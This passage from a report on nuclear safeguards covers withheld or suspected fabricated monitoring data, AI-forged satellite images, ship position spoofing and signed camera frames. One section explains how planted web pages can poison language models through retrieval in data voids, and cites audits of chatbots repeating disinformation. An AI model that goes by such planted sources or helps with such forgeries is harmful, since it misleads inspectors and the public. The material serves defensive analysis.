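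On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a naval test site on the White Sea killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels nearby. The two closest monitoring stations, Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting on 10 August, and two more soon followed. Dawn's *Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* reports that Russian officials told the CTBTO they were having "communication and network issues". The Kremlin said there was nothing to worry about, according to Reuters' *Kremlin says no cause for alarm after nuclear sensors go offline* (2019).

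RFE/RL reported that by 20 August the CTBTO was again receiving data from two of the four stations. On the same day, Reuters' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019) reported that at least one was back online and that nuclear analysts suspected tampering because Russia operates the stations. Anne Pellegrino, an expert at the James Martin Center in California, told DW that the stations had probably kept recording without passing on their data. On this view, Russia withheld the data to keep others from learning about the release. The centre's experts believed that the explosion came from a failed test of a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

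The case against Russia rests on the timing of the outages. Arms Control Wonk's *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019) considers how likely such a coincidence would be. If, for illustration, seven stations were each out of service 5% of the time for unrelated reasons, at least four would be out on about one day in 5,000, or once in 14 years. This calculation assumes that the outages are independent. If the stations send their data through a shared network, one fault could cut off data from all four, which was roughly Russia's explanation. Maintenance records and the stations' own logs could show whether there was a fault or an order to stop, but Russia controls both.

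Withholding the data could hide only part of the evidence, since the CTBTO was also analysing data from other stations near the plume's possible path. The explosion was not a nuclear test, so Russia may have had a motive unrelated to the treaty. Monitoring networks also collect information beyond their intended purpose, and a host country may interrupt them to protect an ordinary military secret.

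### Radiation spikes at Chernobyl

On 24 and 25 February 2022, as Russian troops occupied the exclusion zone around the closed Chernobyl nuclear plant in Ukraine, the zone's automatic monitoring network reported abnormally high gamma radiation. Early accounts suggested that military vehicles had stirred up contaminated soil. Wood, Beresford and colleagues rejected this explanation in *Chornobyl radiation spikes are not due to military vehicles disturbing soil* (2023). Hackaday's *How The 2022 CEZ Event Shows The Fragility Of Environmental Sensors* (2023) notes that wildfires in the zone regularly lift large amounts of contaminated soil into the air without causing such spikes. Later IAEA measurements found no significant increase in radiation.

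If the radiation was not real, something must have gone wrong between the detectors and the published figures. France's radiation safety institute suggested a technical malfunction. *Chernobyl's Radiation Spikes May Be Result Of Russian Equipment Interference, Argue Scientists* (Hale, 2022) reports another theory, that Russian military equipment disturbed the detectors' electronics.

Ruben Santamarta, an independent security researcher, argues instead that the readings had a "cyber" origin, not a physical one (Reversemode, 2024). According to Zero Day's *Radiation Spikes at Chernobyl*, someone asked him after the British-led study appeared whether a hacker could have produced the readings. He had earlier found security flaws in radiation sensors, though not in the types used at Chernobyl. He presented possible evidence of fabrication at a hacking conference in *Seeing Through the Invisible*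 (Santamarta, 2023). His longer 2024 paper, published on his website, describes how he reconstructed the events from open sources and visited laboratories to examine equipment and software.

In a later post, also on Reversemode (2024), Santamarta called the readings "plausibly fabricated" and electromagnetic interference "extremely unlikely". He based the second judgement on the physics of interference and the detectors' electronics. Hackaday adds that the high readings came from many places across the zone, which is also hard to explain by interference. Much of the case for fabrication depends on ruling out physical causes, so a cause that Santamarta did not consider could weaken it. Even if the readings were fabricated, it would still be unclear who did it.

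If each detector had signed its readings, investigators could have narrowed down the cause of the false values. If the signatures were valid, the cause was probably in the detectors or their surroundings, such as a malfunction or interference. If they were not, someone or something must have changed the values after signing. At Chernobyl, the detectors sent their values one way to a central processing system, and outside scientists had to infer the cause from its output.

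### Iran from 2021 to 2026

The IAEA's monitoring record in Iran disappeared in stages. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the agency had installed cameras in workshops that make centrifuge parts. Basic safeguards do not cover these workshops because they contain no nuclear material, but judging whether a state could equip a secret enrichment plant requires knowing how many centrifuges it has built. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the deal's additional monitoring. Under a stopgap arrangement, the cameras kept running, but Iran kept the recordings, which the IAEA could not view, and would hand them over only if the United States lifted sanctions.

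In June 2021, a sabotage attack damaged one of these workshops, at Karaj near Tehran. Iran blamed Israel and removed the four IAEA cameras there. When inspectors examined them in September, they found one camera destroyed and another badly damaged. The destroyed camera's data storage was missing, and Iran did not produce it.

Iranian officials said they were investigating whether the saboteurs had used the IAEA's cameras. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, called the idea absurd and showed one of the cameras to journalists that December. No public evidence supports the allegation, but the agency had difficulty disproving it to Iran's satisfaction because the cameras are sealed to prevent tampering, so the host cannot check what is inside. The two sides eventually agreed that Iranian security officials could examine a sample camera with inspectors present, and the IAEA then installed new cameras.

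By then, the workshop had been without IAEA cameras for about half a year. The surviving recordings did not cover that period, since they ended when Iran took the cameras down. The missing storage might have held pictures of the attack, of ordinary production or of nothing important.

In June 2022, Iran openly removed 27 cameras and other equipment that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal, after the agency's board criticised it over unexplained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. About 40 cameras required by Iran's basic safeguards agreement stayed, so inspectors could still measure how much uranium Iran was enriching, but not how many centrifuges it was making. Even if Iran later handed over every stored recording, the agency would have no footage from after the cameras were removed. The IAEA concluded that it could not restore continuity of knowledge about the production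 of centrifuge parts.

Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites in June 2025. Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency's inspectors left in early July. They later returned to some undamaged facilities but had not gone back to the bombed enrichment plants by the end of 2025. The agency later estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade, when the attacks began.

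The host state was only one cause of this loss. Bombing can destroy cameras, seals and the material they protect, and it gives the host a reason to refuse visits, because they would reveal where the surviving material is. Iran gave a version of this reason in its 2026 reply to the IAEA, described earlier.

If inspectors regain access, they will have to find the material, measure it again and compare the result with their last estimate. Even a small shortfall could matter. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as a significant quantity, or about 42 kg of uranium at 60% enrichment. If inspectors recovered 90% of the 440 kg, the missing 44 kg would exceed that amount. Some of it might be under rubble, but Iran could say so whether or not it was true.

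The problem remained unsolved in September 2026. Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026) reports that Grossi, speaking to the agency's General Conference on 14 September, included Iran among the remaining challenges and said there would be no predictable situation "unless we can work together again". In a message to the same meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for full cooperation so that the agency could verify that Iran's programme was peaceful.

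### Falsification, obstruction and silence

The table lists Iran's three episodes separately. It leaves out the fabricated satellite images from the 2026 Iran war, which did not involve equipment at a monitored site.

| Episode | What happened to the data | What remains disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| KANUPP, 1980–1983 | Cameras failed often and fuel accounts had gaps | Whether anyone tampered or diverted fuel |
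| Iraq, 1997 | Iraq moved equipment out of view; cameras showed darkness or sandbags | Whether Iraq tampered with the cameras themselves |
| Stuxnet, discovered 2010 | Software replayed normal readings to operators | Official responsibility |
| Russia, 2019 | Four stations stopped transmitting | Network fault or deliberate order |
| Karaj, 2021 | Cameras damaged, data storage missing, then no cameras | What happened to the storage |
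| Iran, 2022 | Iran removed 27 cameras | How many centrifuges Iran then built |
| Chernobyl, 2022 | Network reported radiation that was probably not there | Malfunction, interference or fabrication |
| Iran, since June 2025 | Inspectors lost access to bombed sites | Where the enriched uranium is |

Five of the eight episodes (Iraq, Russia and all three from Iran) involved obstruction, removal or missing data. Stuxnet is the only established case of subtle falsification, and it targeted an operator rather than an inspectorate. The Chernobyl readings may also have been falsified, but they were so high that they drew attention immediately. If someone fabricated them, that person was either raising a false alarm or did not mind being noticed. The KANUPP case can't be classified because nobody has shown why the cameras failed. None of the eight episodes is known to have involved poisoning or evading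 an AI model.

Withholding data has practical advantages for a host state. The state doesn't need to know how inspectors analyse their data or keep several data streams consistent with a false story. Withholding is also easy to excuse. Iraq cited an exploding engine and the threat of air attack, and Russia cited its network. Such explanations can be true, and inspectors often can't check them without the access they have just lost. The state can also reverse course if the pressure becomes too great, by switching the lights back on or returning the equipment.

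The disadvantage of withholding data is that inspectors notice at once. Withholding therefore suits a state that can live with suspicion as long as nobody has proof, or one that needs only a limited time. Iraq went three weeks without inspections, and Butler thought some sites would need only a few days to switch to weapons work. An inspectorate can reduce arguments about excuses by deciding in advance how long a gap it will tolerate for each type of material and what it will do if a gap lasts longer.

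Small acts of obstruction are hard to deal with because any one of them could be ordinary disorganisation. UNSCOM's 1998 report lists late declarations, tagged equipment that Iraq had moved without notice, locked rooms with no key, and sites where two different people were introduced to different teams as the director general. UNSCOM considered such incidents relatively few but damaging to confidence.

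### Why successful falsification is missing from the record

The number of known cases is weak evidence of how often states falsify data, because successful falsification goes undetected. Inspectors record a missing camera immediately, but a replayed image that nobody questions stays in the archive as if it were genuine.

Some invented numbers illustrate how large the distortion could be. Suppose that every act of obstruction becomes public but each falsification has only a 10% chance of doing so. If there had been five obstructions and ten falsifications, the public record would include all five obstructions and, on average, one falsification. The chance that it would include at most one falsification is 74%. Someone reading the record would then think obstruction was the main problem, although falsification was twice as common. The real number of hidden falsifications could also be zero.

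Falsification can also take years to emerge. In March 1998, UNSCOM found Iraqi documents from 1993 that described efforts to hide and remove records about ballistic missiles. The documents contradicted Iraq's account of when it had stopped concealing information, but inspectors had already worked for five years without them. UNSCOM also noted that Iraq had begun to disclose several weapons programmes only after inspectors found proof of them. Recent falsification may therefore be undercounted because fewer documents from recent years have come out.

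Confidentiality keeps other cases out of the public record. Ruby reported in 1981 that virtually all of the IAEA's information was classified. Eklund did not name Pakistan even when addressing the agency's board in private. The Christian Science Monitor learned many of its details from officials who thought publicity might work better than secret pressure. If no government wanted to publicise an irregularity, it might never have reached a newspaper. The known cases come mostly from countries that the United States and its allies were already watching closely, so they are a poor guide to where else such problems have occurred.

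Some entries may also be innocent equipment failures. Film cameras affected by humidity, a broken network or a faulty detector can look like sabotage when they fail at a suspicious moment. Investigators tend to remember an outage that followed an explosion more than outages at uneventful times. To judge whether four silent stations or a run of camera failures is unusual, they need the failure history of the same equipment in uneventful periods and in other countries.

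An inspectorate can estimate how often its reviewers miss falsified data by inserting a known number of false records into copies of its data, without telling the reviewers which ones, and counting how many they find. If they found 12 of 40, the inspectorate could estimate that they miss about 70% of falsifications of that kind. It could then judge how much reassurance to take from having found no real falsifications, though it still would not know how many exist.

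## Fabricated satellite images and planted open-source information

An inspectorate owns its cameras and seals, but it buys satellite images from companies and reads documents that anyone could have written. Trade records and ships' position signals also come from people it doesn't supervise. Forging such evidence doesn't require access to a nuclear site. During the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel, forged satellite images reached millions of people.

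### Fake satellite images of the Iran war

Early in the war, the Tehran Times, an English-language newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, posted two images on X that it said showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone strike. DW's *Fact check* (2026) traced the "before" image to a Google Earth picture of a US naval base in Bahrain, dated 10 February 2025. The "after" image was an AI-altered version in which buildings changed shape. The news agency AFP noted that a row of parked cars stood in exactly the same places in the fake as in the year-old original. The post had over 950,000 views, and AFP put the total, including copies in several languages, in the millions.

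Iran had attacked the base in Bahrain. NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) points out that genuine images from the satellite companies Planet Labs and Airbus showed damage there, but not the damage in the fake. Someone who checked only whether Iran had hit the base might therefore have trusted the fake to show how bad the damage was.

An X account posing as MizarVision, a Chinese company that analyses satellite images, posted another fake, which showed the Ras Laffan refinery in Qatar on fire. The tanks were real, but the smoke plumes were all at nearly the same stage, which suggested that the forger had copied a single plume. The real MizarVision does not post on X. Its name made the forgery more believable because the company had published a genuine image of US aircraft at a Saudi air base, as Aris (2026) reports in *China's high quality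 commercial satellites images upend the space-based intelligence balance*.

Another fake image appeared to show that American and Israeli jets had bombed an aircraft painted on the ground while Iran kept its real planes elsewhere. The coordinates printed on the image were gibberish, and AFP detected SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google adds to images made with its AI. A picture of burning oil fields still had the visible mark of Google's Gemini app in one corner. DW also ran that picture through a detection tool, which rated it likely AI-generated with 73% confidence. DW warned that such tools raise false alarms.

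Most of these clues resulted from carelessness. A forger can crop out a visible mark, vary the smoke and print sensible coordinates. Comparison with older images is harder to defeat, because a forger who wants realistic detail usually starts from a real image, and the parts they don't alter still show conditions on the date it was taken. For example, at noon in Bahrain, a 10 m mast casts a shadow about 8.6 m long on 10 February and 6.7 m long on 1 March, a difference an analyst could measure in a sharp commercial image. A careful forger would therefore start from an image taken at the same hour on the same date in an earlier year.

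The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* reports that the New York Times identified more than 110 AI-generated images and videos of all kinds, not just satellite images, in the first two weeks of the war.

### Google Earth's image generator

On 30 July 2026, Google added an image generator to Google Earth, the free atlas of satellite and aerial pictures that many investigators use as a reference. In *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*, Horowitz (2026) invited users to zoom in on a place and type what they wanted to see there, suggesting uses such as rebuilding Pompeii and planning a lakeside house.

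An analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, which tracks nuclear forces, used Google's AI satellite image tool to make a fake silo for Russian intercontinental missiles next to a real one, and challenged readers to tell them apart. The picture appeared in the organisation's *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026). Journalists used the tool to produce fake images of a nuclear site in Iran and a bomb crater in Russia, according to The Straits Times' *'Irresponsible': Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026).

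Google responded that every generated image carried a SynthID watermark, so anyone who doubted an image could check it in the Gemini app. The app had offered this check since November 2025, when Kohli and Richardson (2025) announced it in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. Google also said that it blocked harmful topics. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026), it said that generated images did not appear to other users in the main Google Earth.

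Henk van Ess, a Dutch open-source researcher, told NPR that the tool had refused none of his prompts, including one for a nuclear plant in Iran. Google's checking tool found no SynthID watermark in his images, according to BOOM's *Can we trust Google Earth as evidence anymore?*, and the BBC's verification team got Gemini to describe some of its fakes as real. Tech Brew's *Google Earth, now with a side of potentially harmful fantasy* reports that a popular AI detector gave a screen recording of van Ess's fakes a 0.8% likelihood of being AI-generated. Keeping the fakes out of the shared map also offered little protection, since users could post screenshots.

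These were quick checks, and none measured how often SynthID survives copying. But users crop, compress and repost pictures within minutes, according to *Google Earth AI Fiasco Underscores Why Tech Firms Must Listen* (anlen and Gregory, 2026), which also points out that developers built most detectors to recognise altered faces rather than landscapes. The FAS adds that a casual viewer won't check at all.

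The watermark is still useful when it survives, as it did in the picture of the painted aircraft, because finding it is strong evidence that someone used Google's AI. Its absence is weak evidence that an image is real, since copying may have damaged the mark or the forger may have used another company's tool.

Google withdrew the feature on 31 July, a day after launching it, while it worked on "stronger guardrails". People can still fake satellite images without it, though less conveniently. Months earlier, someone had made the Bahrain fake from a Google Earth picture in several manual steps.

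### Fakes in posts, in archives and on the ground

The IAEA acquires its own images from commercial suppliers, so a fake on social media is a poor way to deceive it. If a post shows a new silo or a burning enrichment plant, the agency can order its own picture of the same coordinates. The satellite company Vantor made a similar check when pictures appeared to show the civilian terminal at Niamey airport in Niger on fire, and told AFP that its own satellite images helped confirm the pictures were fake.

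A posted fake can still raise a false alarm. It can also help a state that a genuine image has exposed. Jake Godin of Bellingcat, an open-source investigation group, told NPR that governments would now be more likely to dismiss real satellite images as fake. An inspectorate that confronts a state with a picture of an undeclared building must therefore be able to prove where the picture came from.

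A fake in a supplier's archive would be much more dangerous, because it would arrive through a channel the agency trusts. The forger would need an accomplice at the company, access to its computers, or a government with power over it. The last of these has precedents. Parada and colleagues describe a Swedish state agency that hid a government organisation's headquarters on aerial photographs by pasting trees and fields over the buildings. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reports that a Dutch company sold it a doctored image of Volkel Air Base in the Netherlands. This was probably the purchase described in an earlier FAS post, in which an analyst tested whether anyone with a credit card could get round the blurring of the base on Google Earth.

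Blurring a site in satellite images draws attention to it, and analysts can often find a clear picture on another platform. The FAS worries that AI could make such censorship harder to notice. A government could ask a company under its influence to alter images of a new missile silo so that it no longer looked suspicious. The FAS expects this would not fool another country's military intelligence, but it could fool analysts who rely on public platforms.

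Doubtful images can pass through a trusted supplier, as happened recently in news photography. During the Iran war, Der Spiegel and other German media found they had received pictures that were very likely AI-generated. The pictures came from an agency, SalamPix, and reached German databases through a French agency, Abaca Press. The Decoder reports that an Iranian photographer admitted passing on images from a platform of Iran's Revolutionary Guards without labelling them. Each buyer had relied on its supplier. A satellite company that collects its own images has a shorter supply chain, but a reseller may not.

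A state can also disguise what is on the ground so that genuine satellite images mislead analysts. In 1998, India prepared for nuclear tests without alerting American analysts, partly by working at night and returning equipment to its usual place by morning. Syria used false walls and a false roof to disguise the typical reactor shape of a building that Israel bombed in 2007. The IAEA later judged that the building was very likely a reactor. American intelligence officials said after the bombing that photographs taken inside the building had helped to identify it.

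For an agency that buys images directly from suppliers, this kind of staging is the most serious of these threats. The state already controls the site and does not need to corrupt a company or know how analysts process their images. The image would pass every check of its origin because a satellite did take it. But the state has to maintain the disguise for years, including during construction, when there is often the most to see.

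### Comparing suppliers, sensors and dates

If an agency always buys from the same company, a state that has influence over that company could hide a site completely. If the agency instead picks at random among five companies for each order, and the state controls one of them, the chance that three orders in a row go to the controlled company is 1 in 125. The controlled company would also not know what the others had delivered. This protection requires the companies to be independent, so five resellers of the same satellite's pictures would not provide it.

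Radar satellites can expose some decoys and make convincing ones more expensive. They send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. An aircraft painted on tarmac would return almost no echo, whereas a real one would usually appear as a cluster of bright points. But a metal-covered dummy might fool both radar and an ordinary camera, and a false roof could hide a building's shape from both.

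Dates help expose both forged and staged images. A real silo takes many months to build, and older pictures should show the access road, the excavation and the heaps of soil. A forger who adds a finished silo to one picture would have to explain why earlier ones show none of this. In *How to Plant a Nuclear Plant in Iran*, which Pixel Envy excerpts, van Ess stresses that Google's archive is valuable because every frame has a date. Bellingcat used that archive to show that Russia's defence ministry published false satellite images in 2014, after the airliner MH17 was shot down over Ukraine.

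Parada and colleagues note that the growing number of satellites and sensors limits what a state can do unobserved. They also suggest AI could check images for signs of manipulation, as a second opinion alongside an expert's. Such a tool would need training on satellite images, because the general detectors performed poorly on the Google Earth fakes.

All these comparisons require images, and companies can restrict access to them. During the Iran war, Planet extended its delay for releasing detailed images of the region from four days to two weeks, and Vantor blocked images of American and allied bases. The Decoder reports that both companies denied acting on government orders. The FAS says Planet blocked the release of images of the Middle East at the US government's request. Both accounts may be right, since a request is not an order and the restrictions changed over time.

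The delay gave forgers two weeks in which few outsiders could check a claim against a recent picture. Investigators had used Planet's images to study a missile strike on a school and a military base in the Iranian town of Minab, and GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, calls timely images essential in such cases. If companies applied the same delay to the IAEA, it would be twice the roughly seven days a state might need to turn plutonium metal into weapon components. Analysts could use suppliers in other countries, such as China, but those suppliers may also answer to a government with a stake in the conflict.

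### Ships that report false positions

Large commercial ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which exists mainly to prevent collisions. Analysts also use it to follow cargoes, including North Korean exports that the UN Security Council banned because of the country's nuclear and missile programmes. AIS messages carry no digital signature, so a receiver cannot tell whether the reported identity and position are true.

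At first, smugglers mostly withheld data. *Recent Activity at Nampo* (Berger, 2018) describes ships that switched off their transponders before entering North Korean waters to load coal or iron. Some then waited outside a port in a neighbouring country, usually China, while their operators falsified the cargo's documents. Broadcasting a false position instead gives a ship an alibi and avoids the suspicion raised by a silent transponder.

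*We tracked a North Korean dark ship*, an article in The Conversation, describes how the tanker New Konk used both methods. In 2020 it broadcast an identification number that belonged to another ship, the Mouson 328. Later that year it entered a Chinese shipyard with a red deck and left with a green one and a new name. In April 2023 it stopped transmitting in the East China Sea. Ten days later its signal placed it off southern China, but satellite images showed that it had never moved.

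Over the next three months, the false track jumped from the Taiwan Strait to the South China Sea and back to the East China Sea. The real ship sailed to North Korea, where a satellite photographed it on 3 July passing oil to another vessel. The false track had stopped that same day. It resumed shortly afterwards in the middle of the Yellow Sea.

Software can catch crude spoofing by checking whether a voyage is physically possible. A tanker that reports two positions 600 km and six hours apart would have had to travel at 100 km/h, about four times a normal speed. But a careful forger can draw a smooth track at 25 km/h, and then analysts need an image of the ship.

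James Byrne of the Open Source Centre, a non-profit research group, presented such a comparison to the Security Council in May 2025. His team had tracked six ships that transmitted positions in other countries while satellites photographed them loading in North Korea, according to the United Nations' *Persistent Pursuit of Nuclear Weapons by Pyongyang*. Governments were slow to act on this evidence. Five of the six were among seven ships proposed for UN sanctions in December 2025, but the sanctions committee had not decided on them by May 2026. Ten governments and the EU's diplomatic service then urged it to hurry in the *Joint Statement on DPRK Sanctions Accountability* (2026), published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

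Russia ended the UN's expert panel on North Korean sanctions in 2024 by vetoing its renewal. The Lloyd's List article *North Korea's sanctioned fleet more active after UN watchdog goes dark* reports that foreign port calls by sanctioned ships linked to North Korea rose from 4 in 2019 to 25 in 2025. Suspected transfers between ships reached 91 in 2025, the most in 11 years. Both counts include only events that researchers noticed, so better tracking could account for part of the increase, and successful spoofing would hide other events.

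A ship can also mislead while openly broadcasting its position. *Uptick in North Korean ships at Russian port suggests coal smuggling scheme* (Sokolin, 2026) reports that at least 13 North Korean ships broadcast positions near a coal terminal in Russia's Far East within about a month. Sokolin thinks they were probably concealing exports of coal or other goods. If the ships really were there, the deception would involve the cargo and its papers, and a satellite image of the ships would only confirm their AIS positions.

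An inspectorate could use AIS to follow a shipment of reactor parts, but these cases suggest treating the reported positions as unverified claims by the ship's operator. A position that analysts show to be false is also informative, because an operator with nothing to hide has little reason to send one.

### Forged documents and planted web pages

Forged documents reached the IAEA long before generative AI. In early 2003, the United States gave it papers that appeared to show Iraq arranging to buy uranium from Niger. One letter, dated 2000, carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's head, told the Security Council on 7 March that its inspectors had concluded the documents were not authentic. The United States and its allies still invaded Iraq less than two weeks later.

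Parada and colleagues, citing ElBaradei's memoir, note that the IAEA's checks on outside information can be as simple as "google searches and common sense". Those checks become less reliable if the forger has also planted the pages that the search finds. The agency's software continuously collects material from the web for analysts to review, and the agency has warned that people could use generative AI to create fake information in open sources.

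A language model may learn from planted pages in training, as in the poisoning experiments described earlier, or find them when it searches for an answer, which is called retrieval. Retrieval is easier for an attacker to exploit because a page can take effect as soon as the search system has collected it. Parada and colleagues suggest having the model retrieve documents from the agency's own library to reduce its errors. Analysts could then see which documents the model used and delete a bad one if they recognised it.

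Obscure subjects are more vulnerable because they have fewer genuine pages to outnumber planted ones. Suppose a library holds three genuine pages about a little-known laboratory, and an adversary plants seven false ones. If a model retrieves five of the ten pages at random, there is a 92% chance that most of them are planted. With 1,000 genuine pages, the chance of retrieving even one of the seven planted pages would be only about 3%. Secret nuclear work is almost by definition a subject with few reliable pages, which researchers call a *data void*.

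The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages. The sites attract few human readers, so some researchers think they are mainly meant to be picked up by software that collects text for AI. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported a test of ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of 450 answers, and 56 answers linked to the network's articles.

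Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues got much lower figures later that year in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* They tested four chatbots and found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the claims were disputed. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its prompts and for including some designed to draw out false answers. They also argued that the chatbots cited the network mainly where better sources were lacking, and that this did not show the network had manipulated the chatbots.

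The wording of the questions probably explains part of the gap. In 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, put 300 questions to four chatbots. About 18% of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state. The share was about a tenth for neutral questions and about a quarter for questions that asked for material to support a pro-Russian view. The institute counted citations, not false answers, so its 18% is not directly comparable with NewsGuard's 33%.

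How often chatbots refuse to answer also matters. In NewsGuard's wider yearly test of false news claims, chatbots repeated the claim in 18% of responses in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025, while refusals fell from 31% to zero. By 2025 the chatbots could search the web, and they answered questions they would previously have declined.

None of these audits shows that planted pages caused the false answers, since a chatbot could have found the same claims elsewhere. To show that, researchers would have to plant harmless invented facts and compare the answers before and after. The audits also covered news about politics and war, for which fact-checkers had already published corrections. A rumour about an obscure laboratory may have no published correction, and ten pages that repeat it may all have copied the same planted document. An analyst therefore needs to trace such pages to their origin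 before counting them as separate evidence.

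## Tests of seals, tamper-indicating cameras and signed sensor data

Pictures from an inspectorate's own camera are easier to trace to their source than rumours on the web, because the camera signs them. The signature can be trusted only while the camera's enclosure protects the signing key, and many enclosures depend on seals. Of these protections, seals have the worst published test results.

### How a camera signs a frame

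The camera adds a counter and the time to the frame. It then computes a *hash* of all this data, a fixed-length number that almost certainly changes if any of the data changes. It uses a secret *private key* to turn the hash into a signature, which it sends with the frame. Headquarters recomputes the hash from the data it received and uses the matching *public key* to check that the signature fits the hash.

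A toy version with small numbers shows the steps. Suppose a camera takes one frame an hour. One record consists of the counter (4), the hour (9) and three pixels with brightness 12, 15 and 11. The camera multiplies these by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, adds the results and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

h = (1×4 + 2×9 + 3×12 + 4×15 + 5×11) mod 33 = 173 mod 33 = 8

The private key is 7. The camera raises the hash to that power and again keeps the remainder:

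s = 8⁷ mod 33 = 2

The public key is 3. Headquarters raises the signature to that power and gets 2³ = 8, which matches the hash of the record it received, so it accepts the frame.

| What the adversary does | What headquarters finds | Exposed? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the last pixel from 11 to 14 | The hash is now 23, but the signature gives 8 | Yes |
| Deletes frame 4 | The counter jumps from 3 to 5 | Yes |
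| Presents frame 4 again a day later | The signature is valid, but the counter should be 28 | Yes |
| Does the same and changes the counter to 28 | The hash is now 32, but the signature gives 8 | Yes |
| Puts a photograph of the hall in front of the lens | Everything matches | No |
| Corrupts the sensor so that it records wrong values | Everything matches | No |
| Steals the private key and signs an invented frame | Everything matches | No |

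The example is a small version of RSA, a long-established signature scheme. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private key from the public one, and about one altered frame in 33 would have the right hash by chance. Real schemes use numbers so large that neither is a practical concern.

The counter reveals a deletion only when a later frame arrives. If someone removes the newest frames, headquarters has to notice that expected pictures are missing. The IAEA handbook describes a data centre in Vienna that collects status reports from remote equipment every night and checks for missing scenes. These reports need authentication too, since a forged one could hide a camera failure. Commands sent to the equipment also need it, because someone able to reset the clock could make the time stamps misleading.

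### Who holds the key

Safeguards equipment has historically relied on shared secret keys, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Cryptography in Safeguards* (2013). With a shared key, anyone who can check a record can also forge one, and a trustworthy person has to manage the copies. A camera that uses a public and a private key can generate both itself and release only the public one. When the IAEA shares such a camera with another inspectorate or a state, each partner can check the pictures without being able to forge them.

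Headquarters still has to be sure that it has the right public key for each camera. If an adversary substituted their own key, headquarters would accept their forgeries and reject the camera's real pictures. A *certificate authority* prevents this by certifying which key belongs to which device. The IAEA could be its own certificate authority, but Sandia National Laboratories warns that the whole system fails if someone compromises the authority.

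Guessing a 128-bit key is not a realistic attack. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer trying 10 million billion of them every second would need about a million billion years to try them all. An attacker could more plausibly steal the key, either by tampering with a device or through an insider. Keys are also vulnerable if they are not truly random.

Johnston, Timmons and Warner (2007) argue in *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering* that standard cryptography is a poor fit for safeguards. They note that codebreakers have defeated methods that experts once thought secure, and that a state can afford good codebreakers. The host also knows what happened in its own facility and may insist on seeing the source code, so it often knows both the original data and the method. The calculations can be too demanding for a cheap processor, and cryptography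 gives little protection once an intruder gets inside the device.

Some of these objections have weakened. By 2016, a Sandia device could sign 128 kilobytes of data in about 5 milliseconds. Cryptographers also design modern signatures to stay secure even if the adversary knows the message and the method. A break-in is still a danger, which is why seals and tamper sensors surround the key.

Johnston and his co-authors propose a method that protects data recorded before a break-in. The device stores a large supply of random substitution tables. It encodes each digit with a new table, then immediately erases that table. An intruder who opens the device later can see the code for the real digit, but not the code that any other digit would have had. With decimal digits, the intruder has a 1 in 9 chance of guessing each false digit's code, so a forgery that changes five digits would succeed about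 once in 59,000 attempts.

However, the method needs a lot of memory. In the recommended version, every half byte of data uses up a table of about 8 bytes, so a 1-megabyte picture would use up about 16 megabytes of tables. The method is therefore better suited to a radiation counter than to a camera that records for years.

They also consider it undesirable to keep the data secret from the host, which will want to know what the equipment in its facility is recording. The IAEA handbook makes an exception for measurements that would help an operator hide small diversions within an instrument's errors. It suggests that these measurements may need protection until the instrument is next recalibrated. Inspectors could then show them to the host without revealing the instrument's current errors.

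### The IAEA's surveillance camera

The IAEA's current camera is part of its next generation surveillance system, which the agency planned to introduce from 2012. The camera protects its data with three layers of cryptography, according to the IAEA, and has several layers of passive and active tamper indication. Passive measures leave visible traces when someone interferes with the equipment, while active measures use sensors that respond during the attempt.

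The camera's sealed core holds the optical sensor and the keys, and technicians can replace parts outside it without putting the authenticity of the data at risk. The IAEA can therefore let outside companies repair the camera without giving them access to the keys, which matters for equipment that stays in use for many years. The camera can take up to one picture a second and can start recording on a signal from another sensor or an electronic seal.

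*A Systems Approach to Tamper Protection*, an early Sandia paper by Myre and Eaton, set out the reasons for combining several kinds of tamper indication. Passive traces take time to examine, but they can help establish intent. Active sensors are quick to read but more prone to false alarms. Status monitoring is also quick to read, but a fault it reports may come from sabotage or an unreliable part.

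Myre and Eaton also warned that someone could disguise tampering as poor reliability by exposing equipment to conditions it was not built for. Their example system therefore carried radiation detectors and labels that recorded excessive heat and humidity. Humidity records might have helped settle the argument over the failing cameras at the KANUPP reactor by showing whether the air inside the boxes had been damp enough to explain the failures, but they would not have shown whether someone had made it damp.

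The IAEA has developed a separate battery-powered lamp to keep rooms from going dark, as they did in Iraq in 1997. A host could still cover the lamp or put sandbags in front of the equipment, but it could no longer blame a power cut for a dark picture.

The camera took more than five years to develop. Independent parties assessed it during procurement, according to *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)* (2014), a presentation on its introduction. Publishing detailed results would reassure governments but also help attackers, so people outside the programme largely have to trust that the camera resists tampering.

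### Checking that the scene is real

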